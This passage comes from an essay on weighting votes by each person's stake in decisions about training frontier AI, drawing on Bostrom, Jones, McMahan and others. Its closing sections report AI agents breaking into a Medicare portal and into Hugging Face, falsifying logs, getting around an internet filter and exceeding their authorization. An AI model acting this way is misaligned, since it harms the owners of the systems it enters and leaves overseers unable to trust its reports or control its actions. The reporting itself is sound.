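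Pairwise weights take more work because each pair of options needs its own set of weights. Three options make three pairs, but ten make 45. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit this could be tedious and offer their principle as a guide for cases where nobody can apply it in full.

Pairwise weights also give power to whoever writes the list of options. If the company only lets people vote on whether to train now or after the tests, a worker who would lose her job either way gets no votes for that loss. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, a preprint on how groups authorize decisions, notes that a person who picks the less harmful of two options has not agreed to leave out the others. The list itself therefore needs a vote or some other check, with the worker's job counted among the stakes.

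### Baselines, gains and losses

A comparison between two options doesn't need a baseline. If a worker is two years better off without training than with it, her stake is two years, whichever option counts as normal. A baseline matters when someone leaves the alternative vague or treats losses differently from gains.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since 170,000 people already die every day. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which assumes that humanity would be safe if it stopped. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because it would cure aging. In his simplest model, launching it immediately kills everyone with probability x, so launching increases life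 expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent threshold is based only on life expectancy and relies on a speculative gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, his formula would put the threshold at 33 percent. But he is right that a person's stake in building superintelligence depends on what would happen to her without it. Counting only the danger amounts to assuming that nobody would die if it weren't built.

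For negotiated agreements, Christiano measures stakes from the no-agreement point, which is what each side would have if the talks failed. A worker who needs the job therefore has more at stake than the employer. Christiano calls these actual stakes and distinguishes them from ex ante stakes, which ignore how resources are distributed. Two workers with the same skills and ambitions may have the same ex ante stake in a job, but if one of them can't pay next month's rent, that worker has a higher actual stake.

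Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, argues that gains as well as losses can give a person a claim to a say in a decision. Some theorists think only losses do. Bengtson quotes Frederick Whelan, who thought the all-affected principle was offered "in a spirit of defensiveness", as a way for people to protect themselves from costs. Ben Saunders finds it far from obvious that people need a vote on actions that benefit them. Bengtson replies that theorists usually base the principle on people's opportunity to protect their interests or on self-government, and that both reasons apply to gains too. His reply seems right. If a city votes on whether to start a vaccination program, the people it would save have interests to protect, even though rejecting it would leave them no worse off than they are now.

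A compromise would count both gains and losses but give losses, say, double weight. Who gets the extra votes then depends on the baseline. Suppose training would make the investor two years better off and the worker two years worse off, leaving aside the risk of extinction. If the baseline is no training, the worker's loss counts for 4 and the investor's gain counts for 2. If the company has already announced the training run and people treat it as the baseline, canceling it is a loss to the investor, so her stake counts for 4 and the worker's counts for 2. A company could therefore gain votes for its investors by starting early.

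Brighouse and Fleurbaey's function f, which gives more weight to changes for people who are badly off, doesn't have this problem. Suppose the worker's welfare would be 9 without training and 7 with it, and the investor's would be 20 without it and 22 with it. If f is the square root, the worker's weight is about 0.35 and the investor's about 0.22, whichever option counts as normal.

### Net and gross stakes

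A training run may make the investor richer and may also kill her, so her stake depends on whether the gain and the danger cancel out. Three quantities are needed to calculate it:

- L, the extinction loss, is what she would lose if humanity died out, in years of good life.
- Δp, the added risk, is the extra probability of extinction that training carries compared with not training.
- g, her other gain, is her expected net gain or loss from training, leaving extinction aside, also in years of good life.

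The added risk costs her Δp·L years on average. Her net stake sets this against her other gain:

net stake = |g − Δp·L|

Her gross stake adds them together:

gross stake = |g| + Δp·L

Suppose L is 40 years for everyone and Δp is 5 percent, so each person's expected loss from the added risk is 2 years. The investor would gain 2 years' worth of welfare from training, the worker would lose 2, and the farmer would neither gain nor lose.

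| | Other gain (g) | Cost of added risk (Δp·L) | Net stake | Gross stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | +2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Worker | −2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Farmer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The investor's gain offsets her added risk of death, so her net stake is zero, but her gross stake is as large as the worker's and twice the farmer's. The two measures give the same result for the worker, because training harms her in both ways, and for the farmer, who is affected only by the risk. They differ only for people who stand to gain from training.

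A person's net and gross stakes can differ greatly. At Bostrom's threshold of about 97 percent risk, a person with 40 years left loses about 39 expected years to the risk and gains about 39 from the small chance of a very long life. Her net stake is zero, and her gross stake is about 78 years.

Welfare arguments call for net stakes, because the theorem on weighted majorities sets each person's weight equal to the difference between how they fare under the two options. Gross weights, which add gains and losses together, can pick the worse option. Suppose two investors, one worker and one farmer vote on a training run, and each loses 0.8 years from its added risk of 2 percent. On balance, each investor would be 1.2 years better off, the worker 2.8 years worse off and the farmer 0.8 years worse off. With net weights, the proposal loses by 2.4 to 3.6. With gross weights, each investor has 2.8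 votes (a gain of 2 years plus a loss of 0.8), and the proposal wins by 5.6 to 3.6, although it leaves the four of them 1.2 years worse off in total.

Gross stakes also depend on how finely someone divides up the effects. The investor's gain of 2 might consist of 3 years' worth of dividends minus 1 year's worth of trouble from a noisy data center near her house. If gains and losses never cancel out, her gross stake is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 instead of 4. By the same method, a person would have an enormous stake if the decision changed her life in a hundred small ways that left her no better or worse off overall. A defender of gross stakes could plausibly reply that the danger of death deserves separate treatment and noise doesn't, but this is a moral claim about death that needs its own argument.

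Arguments from respect and autonomy fit gross stakes better, because a decision can affect a person's life even when their net stake in it is zero. If a surgeon calculated that an operation would leave the life expectancy of Bostrom's heart patient unchanged, she would still have a claim to decide whether to have it, and the hospital should not decide for her at random.

The surgeon's calculation also requires a judgment about how much a better life is worth compared with a longer one, and that judgment seems to be the patient's to make. Bostrom's model includes weights for the quality of life before and after superintelligence. Suppose a launch has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but if it succeeds, a person who had 40 years left will have 60. If every year counts the same, launching gives her 30 expected years instead of 40. If life after the launch would be twice as good, those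 30 years are worth 60 at her current quality of life. Whoever chooses the quality weight therefore decides both which option is in her interest and how much she has at stake.

Farzulla wants to determine who is affected before weighing one person's benefit against another's harm, so that a favorable total can't leave out anyone whose consent is required. Using gross stakes applies the same caution to gains and harms within a single life. One could use both measures, giving anyone with a gross stake information, a hearing and some minimum vote, and using net stakes to set the remaining voting weights. This would resemble Bengtson and Nielsen's idea that everyone needs enough of a say. It would depart from the theorem, but only slightly if the minimum were small.

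### Stakes that don't fit on one scale

All of these formulas assume that a single number can represent everything a person has at stake. Farzulla doubts this is always possible. A sum of money may leave out dignity, rights or irreversible harm. A scale of subjective welfare can also be stretched for one person and not for another, which changes the ratio of their stakes even though nothing in their lives has changed.

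Adding up people's stakes can hide how much each person would lose, even when the numbers are accurate. The worker's loss of two good years equals 17,520 hours, so an extra hour for each of 17,520 people would balance it in the total. Farzulla warns against totals that let many trivial gains balance one person's chance of a catastrophic loss, unless people intend that trade. If a right should not be traded away, he would remove the options that violate it before anyone votes.

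When stakes are hard to measure on a common scale, he suggests reporting several figures for each person or treating different kinds of affected people separately. For frontier AI, that might mean one figure for the risk of death and another for income. This is more honest than forcing them into one total, but a single vote can't be weighted by two different amounts, so someone would have to combine the figures or hold separate votes.

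He also proposes calculating the result under every plausible measurement to see whether it changes. He would report the vote on the village road as unresolved, since the road loses if the detour takes ten hours and wins if it takes six. That seems better than pretending to know, though the village still has to decide whether to build the road.

The axiom in Farzulla's title is much stricter than majority rule. Under it, no commitment should bind a person who didn't authorize it, and her standing should be weighted by her stake. Read literally, the axiom gives everyone with any stake a veto, so the size of the stake makes no difference. Size matters only if a smaller share of the total stake is enough to authorize a commitment, which he treats as a relaxation of the axiom. The preprint also proposes a formula that combines stakes with agreement and information to predict how badly coordination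 will go, but the formula did not work as a single predictor in Farzulla's own simulations. His warnings about measurement don't depend on it.

### Exaggerated stakes

People who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate. In a vote between two options, a bigger claim adds votes to the side a person prefers, so she can't do worse by claiming as much as the rules allow. If the limit is 10 years, anyone who prefers one option to the other will claim 10, and the result is one person, one vote again.

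People or officials can cheat when they set the weights, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that this problem doesn't affect the voting itself. Once the weights are fixed, nobody gains by voting against her real preference, just as under ordinary majority rule.

Officials could rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as a person's age, address and occupation. They can check whether someone works as a translator much more easily than how distressed she would be to stop. But this favors documented stakes, and companies can still hire experts to produce generous forecasts of what their investors would gain.

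Another remedy is to make people give something up to claim a large stake. Willingness to pay does this, since someone who exaggerates may have to hand over the money, but it also gives the investor 200 times the farmer's vote. Quadratic voting, with an equal budget of credits for everyone, would make people who exaggerate use up more of their credits, without favoring the rich.

### Voting weight and real power

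Even perfectly measured voting weights may not give people influence in proportion to their stakes. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting, among all the ways the other voters could vote, the cases in which her vote decides the outcome.

In the earlier example, a voter with one vote faces three voters with two votes each, and four votes are needed to win. The other three can vote in eight ways, and together they cast 0, 2, 4 or 6 votes in favor. Adding her one vote never turns a defeat into a majority, so her power is 0 out of 8. For a voter with two votes, the others cast 2 or 3 votes in favor in four of the eight cases, and her votes then produce a majority. Her power is 4 out of 8, or one half, the same as if the three larger voters had one vote each and the smallest voter didn't exist.

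If the four voters have stakes of 1, 2, 2 and 2, weighting their votes by stake still ensures that the side with more at stake wins, which is enough for the welfare argument. It is much less satisfying as a way of showing respect, because the vote of the person with the smallest stake can never change the result.

Weighting by power instead of votes wouldn't solve this in a small group. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that in a simple vote with two voters, either one has all the power or they share it equally, so a person with 60 percent of the stakes can't have 60 percent of the power. But they don't insist on exact proportions, only that people with more at stake have more power.

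The gap between weight and power is negligible when billions of people vote individually, but it returns if they vote in blocs. Suppose one group of countries represents one billion people, three other groups represent two billion each, and each group casts all its votes together on a treaty about frontier AI. The smallest group would have no power under majority rule, even if its people faced the same danger as everyone else.

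Power also depends on what happens before and after the vote. Farzulla lists agenda control, default rules and freedom in carrying out a decision among the things that make equal votes unequal in practice. A public veto over a training run, for example, would have little effect if the run started automatically before anyone had time to use the veto.

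## Whether everyone loses the same if humanity dies out

In the calculations of net and gross stakes, the investor, the worker and the farmer each had 40 good years to lose. But if the investor were 80 and the farmer 20, the farmer would probably lose many more years by dying.

People who call extinction an equal stake argue that each person would lose everything she has, however rich she is. What she has includes more than her own life. When someone dies in the ordinary way, her children, friends and work usually outlast her, but extinction would end those too. It would also end humanity, which matters to many people apart from anyone they know. (Whether people who would never be born have stakes of their own is a separate question.)

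The gap between what the old and the young lose narrows if we count the loss of their loved ones. If a 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has 8, the 20-year-old loses 7.5 times as much. Now suppose the 80-year-old has three grandchildren aged 20, and each year of their lives matters to her a tenth as much as a year of her own. Her loss rises to 8 + 3 × 60 × 0.1 = 26 years. If the 20-year-old has four grandparents aged 80 and gives their years the same weight, her loss rises only to about 63 years, which is about 2.4 times the 80-year-old's.

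Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out between the generations. That may be true for his question, the best date for launching superintelligence, but it isn't true of how much each person would lose. Counting loved ones as part of a person's stake would count grandchildren twice, since they already have votes of their own. It would also give a widow without children fewer votes on her own survival than a neighbor with a big family, which is hard to defend.

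Concern for humanity's future also affects how much a person has to lose. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that people who value only their own survival should accept even bigger risks. People with an interest in humanity's survival have more to lose than people without one, so stakes are more equal if everyone has that interest, whether or not they think about it.

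### How much a person loses by dying

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because by then that person no longer exists. If he was right, nobody has a stake in avoiding extinction, except perhaps to avoid the fear beforehand. The usual reply is that death is bad because it leaves a person with a worse life than she would otherwise have had. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan calls the simplest version the Life Comparative Account, which measures the loss by how much better the longer life would have been.

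The table compares four ways of measuring the loss. It assumes that without extinction the 20-year-old would live to 80, the 80-year-old to 88, and a five-year-old in a poor country to 60. Each row has its own unit, so values can be compared only within a row.

| | 20-year-old | 80-year-old | Five-year-old in a poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal worth of each life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Years of good life lost | 60 | 8 | 55 |
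| Years lost, weighted by ties to one's future | 28 | 7 | 14 |
| Years lost, with priority to short lives | 4.5 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

The equal figures reflect an argument by the philosopher John Harris. In *Value of Life*, he writes that people who want to go on living all value the rest of their lives equally, and that none of them knows how long that will be. This explains why an 80-year-old may want to live as much as a 20-year-old does. But the argument relies on people not knowing when they will die, and they do know something about how long they have. It also seems to be about how much people value their lives, and two people can value the rest of their lives equally even if one has longer to live.

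Counting the years each person would lose gives the child slightly fewer than the 20-year-old, although she is 15 years younger. As *Premature Death as a Normative Concept* explains, this measure depends on how long the particular person would otherwise have lived, not on average life expectancy. So poverty that shortens a child's life also reduces her stake in staying alive. Officials could instead measure everyone against a standard lifespan of 80, which would give the child 75 years but the 80-year-old none.

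McMahan thinks years lost are the wrong measure for the very young, because they make death just after a person begins to exist the worst death of all. He finds it hard to believe that a fetus of 28 weeks loses more by dying than a teenager does. On his own view, the Time-Relative Interest Account, the loss also depends on how strongly a person is connected to her future self by memories, beliefs, desires and character. The simplest form of the formula in *Severity and death* is

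b = w × r

where b is how bad the death is, w is the well-being lost, and r is the strength of those connections. A fetus has an enormous w and an r close to zero. In McMahan, *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, he adds that the connections normally weaken with time, so that a benefit next year gives a person a stronger interest now than the same benefit in 40 years.

McMahan doesn't give numbers for r. In the table, each future year is assumed to count 3 percent less than the one before it, and the child's connections are assumed to be half as strong as an adult's. On these assumptions, the 20-year-old loses about four times as much as the 80-year-old, instead of 7.5 times.

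In *The Badness of Dying Early*, the philosopher John Broome says McMahan's account can give incoherent advice. In his example, a woman's memories at 95 will connect her well to herself at 30 but badly to herself at 90. At 90 she needs a painful treatment to reach 95. On McMahan's account, the treatment is against her interests at 90, yet at 30 she had reason to stop her older self from refusing it. McMahan replies that the example is impossible, because any memory from age 30 that she has at 95 must still be in her brain at 90. He also thinks that frustrating one's later interests can be rational, as when a young idealist signs away an inheritance because he expects to become greedy.

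McMahan's account suits voting in one respect, since it can measure the strength of a person's interests at the time of the vote. But someone with advanced dementia may have only weak connections to herself next year, so on this account she would have a very small stake in staying alive. Officials would also need to know how strongly each voter is connected to her future, which nobody knows how to measure.

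The last row applies Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea of priority for the worse off to the length of a whole life, using the square root again. The child would live 5 years instead of 60, and √60 − √5 is about 5.5. On this measure she has more at stake than the 20-year-old, because dying at five is so bad. *Healthcare Priorities* includes a similar argument for treating young patients first, that a person who dies young is worse off than one who dies old.

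Priority for the worse off can also favor the old, if being badly off means having little time left. Bostrom considers both versions. He rejects the idea that having lived fewer years strengthens a person's claim. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old just because he has lived fewer years. Comparing whole lifespans, as the table does, treats the two patients alike.

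On three of the four measures, the 20-year-old has four to ten times as much to lose as the 80-year-old. So on most accounts of why death is bad, people do not have an equal stake in extinction, but their stakes are far more equal than those measured by willingness to pay, which gave the investor 200 times the farmer's vote.

### When AI might also lengthen life

An 80-year-old has fewer years to lose than a 20-year-old and less time to wait for better medicine. If superintelligence could cure aging, the 80-year-old should be more willing to accept the risk of building it. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are comfortable and secure.

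His simplest model used the average of 40 remaining years of life, and changing that figure shows how much age matters. The delays in the table are calculated assuming that a successful launch gives everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years and that safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 10 percent of its current level each year.

| | 20-year-old | Average person | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
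| Years left without superintelligence | 60 | 40 | 8 |
| Highest acceptable risk, if success means 1,400 years | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Highest acceptable risk, if success adds 20 years | 25% | 33% | 71% |
| Best delay, if launching today carries a 20% risk | 4 years | 8 months | none |
| Best delay, if launching today carries a 50% risk | 12.7 years | 9.4 years | none |

With a gain of 1,400 years, nearly everyone should accept nearly any risk if they cannot wait. With a gain of 20 years, the 80-year-old should accept a risk almost three times as high as the 20-year-old. A person of any age with one year to live should accept a 95 percent risk, since 5 percent of 21 years is slightly more than one year.

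The best delay, t, comes from the formula in Bostrom's appendix:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 for 10 percent a year), and p is the risk of launching today. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. For the 80-year-old, m₀ is one in eight. Waiting a year would lower a 50 percent risk by 5 percentage points, but she would have about a 12 percent chance of dying during that year.

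The formula assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year. The assumed chance is much too high for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly chance of dying is less than one in a thousand, so she should be willing to wait longer than the table shows.

Poor people may have a different reason to hurry, because their quality of life could improve more. If the five-year-old would live 20 years longer after a successful launch, the highest risk worth taking for her is 27 percent. If her life would also be twice as good, it is 63 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off therefore favors an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor countries, but he says this doesn't close the gap.

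These results can reverse who has the bigger stake. Suppose a launch carries a 30 percent risk of extinction and adds 20 years to everyone's life if it succeeds. The extinction loss, L, now includes the extra years, so it is 80 for the 20-year-old and 28 for the 80-year-old. The 20-year-old's net stake is |20 − 0.3 × 80| = 4 years, and she should vote against the launch. The 80-year-old's is |20 − 0.3 × 28| = 11.6 years, and she should vote for it. With votes proportional to stakes, the 80-year-old gets nearly three times as many votes as the 20-year-old, even though she would lose fewer years if humanity died out.

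These numbers depend on how much people value very long lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even with a small bonus added. For the average person facing a 20 percent risk, discounting the future by 3 percent a year increases the best delay he finds from 8 months to 2.6 years. He warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

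Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70 years. On this view, the old have little to lose and the young have a great deal, so the best date for a launch would be much later. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

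Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that people should take much smaller risks if AI only makes them richer than if it also lengthens their lives. In his main model, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction. The highest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
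|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This raises the acceptable risk so much because extra years of life and the danger of extinction are measured in the same units, while a rich person gets little from becoming richer. Even infinite consumption wouldn't justify a risk above 7.1 percent if γ is 2 and life expectancy stays the same. Jones gives everyone the same death rate, so his results don't distinguish the old from the young.

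In Jones's simpler model, the rich and the poor can have different reasons to accept or refuse the risk from AI. Using AI for longer is worthwhile if the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10 percent growth and a 2 percent risk, that ratio is 5. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption to the average American, who should therefore refuse. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much, and she should accept until her consumption reaches about 86 percent of the American average.

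In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom doubts that people's preferences match these calculations. He predicts that most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it seems plausible for people who care about more than their own lifespan. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and says that building superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would at least let the 80-year-old decide for herself whether the gamble is worth it, though officials would still have to guess at her values to calculate the weight of her vote.

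### Catastrophes that spare some people

A catastrophe caused by AI might kill many people without killing everyone. Bostrom says it is far from certain that a superintelligence with bad goals would kill all humans, and suggests that the risk in his model could stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. That fraction matches the risk to a person who is as likely to die as anyone else, but not the risk to someone in a country that the catastrophe would probably spare.

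A nuclear war started by an AI hacking an early warning system would first kill people in the countries under attack. Suppose training an AI adds a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the people in one country and 10 percent in another, and everyone has 40 years left to live. Each person's expected loss is 1.6 years in the first country (0.05 × 0.8 × 40) and 0.2 years in the second, a ratio of eight to one. If training also adds a 1 percent chance of extinction, everyone loses another 0.4 years. The totals are then 2 years and 0.6 years, and the ratio falls to about three to one.

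These figures leave out what survivors would lose, such as food supplies, trade and relatives abroad. They also leave out differences within a country. An investor who can afford a remote, well-stocked shelter has less to fear than her neighbors, so she has a smaller stake in avoiding the catastrophe. That alone should give her fewer votes. But her net stake weighs her gains from training against her risk, so a smaller risk can leave her with more votes in favor of training.

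Jones's model treats a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people the same as a 10 percent chance of extinction, since each person has the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. They have a good reason to feel this way even if they think only about people alive now. If 10 percent of people die, most of a victim's friends and family probably survive, along with her life's work.

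### Ignoring differences in years

A defender of equal stakes could accept that people would lose different numbers of years and still count their losses equally. On this view, any loss above some threshold, say one year of good life, counts the same, because each person stands to lose everything she has. Health economists have a similar measure called proportional shortfall, the share of a person's remaining healthy life that she would lose. In an extinction, that share is 100 percent for everyone.

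How people think about killing supports the threshold view. McMahan considers a man who will die tomorrow and will only lie in bed until then. Killing him painlessly seems seriously wrong even though he loses almost nothing. McMahan's explanation is that killing him fails to respect him as an autonomous person, not that it damages his interests. If exposing people to a risk of extinction without their agreement is disrespectful in the same way, it wrongs the 80-year-old as much as the 20-year-old. But the proportionality principle gives people power according to their interests, so this argument supports adding something to the principle, such as an equal minimum vote.

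Many people also dislike ranking lives by age. Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* quotes Harris's description of the opposing idea, that dying in old age is a misfortune but not a tragedy. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, members of the public discussed who should get treatment in the pandemic and strongly rejected that idea as arbitrary and unfair. They were discussing medical treatment, but people who object to age deciding who gets a ventilator would probably also object to losing votes as they age. A threshold also means officials don't have to predict how long each voter will live.

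Treating everyone's loss from extinction as equal can lead to worse decisions. Suppose ten retirees with 8 years left and five students with 60 years left vote on a training run that would give each of them benefits worth one good year but add a 5 percent risk of extinction. Each retiree gains 1 year and loses an expected 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6. Each student gains 1 and loses an expected 3, for a net loss of 2. If votes are weighted by these net gains and losses, the students win by 10 to 6. If everyone's loss from extinction counts as 40 years, each person's expected loss is 2 years and the benefit is still 1, so every vote has a weight of 1 and the retirees win by 10 to 5. The run then goes ahead, although it leaves the group an expected 4 years worse off in total.

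Even if we treat everyone's loss as equal, someone also has to judge how large it is compared with losing a job. In the earlier example, where L was 40 for everyone, the worker had twice the farmer's stake. If L is 8, she has six times the farmer's stake, and if L is 60, less than twice.

The threshold creates a problem for people near it. If the threshold is one year, a cancer patient with 13 months to live has the same extinction stake as a newborn, and a patient with 11 months has a much smaller one. A threshold of one day would remove nearly all such cases, but it would treat a loss of two days as equal to a loss of 60 years.

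## Who gains, who loses and who decides on frontier AI now

The investor's gain of two good years and the worker's loss of two were illustrations. Nobody has measured the gains and losses from frontier AI in years of life, but economists have measured who owns the computers, who uses the systems and which workers are falling behind. They have also made projections, which are far less certain.

### Computers, users and income

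Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists 500 large AI computing clusters. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent, and governments and universities most of the rest. The list covers only a fraction of the world's clusters, so these shares are rough, but no plausible correction would give Africa or Latin America a large share.

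American policy could widen the gap. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centers abroad. If he imposes them, countries without advanced chips will have a harder time getting any on their own soil.

AI use is spread more evenly than ownership of the hardware. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that about 25 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14 percent in poorer ones. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found a much wider gap in use of its Claude models. Adjusted for population, use was 4.6 times the world average in Singapore and 0.2 times in Nigeria, a ratio of 23 to 1. Microsoft's figures count anyone who uses AI at all, while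 Anthropic's also reflect how much they use it.

The income gains are mostly projections. The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025) modeled the world economy and projected that AI would raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income ones, partly because fewer people in poor countries do work that AI can help with or take over. The IMF's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024) put the share of jobs exposed to AI at about 60 percent in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. So the worked example's figure of zero for the farmer's other gain is a reasonable guess for many people in poor countries, who have less to gain from AI than Americans do and fewer jobs to lose to it.

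Poor countries could still lose indirectly. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that over the next few decades AI might reverse the long trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. No one has observed such a reversal so far.

### Owners, workers and people starting out

Within rich countries, the profits go mainly to people who are already rich. In 2025, the wealthiest tenth of US households held almost nine-tenths of the value of all shares and mutual funds owned by households, and the poorer half held about 1 percent, according to the Federal Reserve. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses a model to project that AI could narrow the gap in wages, because it can do a lot of well-paid office work, but widen the gap in wealth, because the same well-paid people own shares that rise in value.

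The evidence on jobs is more disputed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with older workers in the same jobs and with young workers in less exposed ones. Employment of the exposed young workers had fallen by 13 percent relative to the others since late 2022. An August 2026 update put the gap at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement of workers.

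Other researchers have found much less. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They found no average effect on either and could rule out effects larger than about 2 percent. The Yale Budget Lab (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT.

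These findings can all be true. A young person whom a firm never hires doesn't appear in a survey of people who have jobs, and a small group of beginners barely moves a national average. It's less clear whether AI caused the American gap, because technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm. That removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole firm, but not of those that hit its junior programmers hardest. The evidence supports a loss for some young workers, but its size is uncertain and so, in part, is its cause. It doesn't yet support treating the worker's two lost years as typical.

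People who live near data centers bear a smaller but more certain burden. KJZZ reports complaints about noise and environmental damage, and opposition to unlimited data center construction among voters of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections.

### The Medicare portal

Some harms from frontier AI cross borders without anyone intending them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks on its own) broke into an Australian government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site.

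OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. There it found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or that it had deleted anything.

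News of the breach took more than three months to reach the public. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after reviewing old training and test runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
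| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the weakness exists |
| September 19 | By about this date the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach from New York |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, which its own security team had on record for at least 29 of those days. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. But the Australian government had not detected the break-in itself, and then took another nine days to pass the news from one office to another.

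Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the hack's impact "relatively minor", and that OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Marles also described the agent's contact with other Australian sites as entirely normal, but the tabled documents record a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them.

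If votes were given in proportion to stakes, Australians would get very few over this incident, because each of them lost almost nothing. They had a stronger claim to be told about it, because the same method might have worked on a more sensitive server, and for 83 days nobody outside OpenAI could have checked. Australia has since set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and Information Age reports that the case has strengthened the government's position on an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could set conditions on what OpenAI sells in Australia, but it would be much harder to enforce against tests the company runs on its own computers in another country.

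### Who sets the pace of training

A few companies decide when to train frontier models, and in 2026 some of them paused training. The first pauses followed a July incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

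OpenAI halted some work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web access, the Press Trust of India reported. It would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorization in internal tests.

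These pauses slowed the companies in a race, which is evidence that their leaders take some dangers seriously. But the same people decided when to stop, how long to wait and what counted as safe enough to continue. They can also change their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

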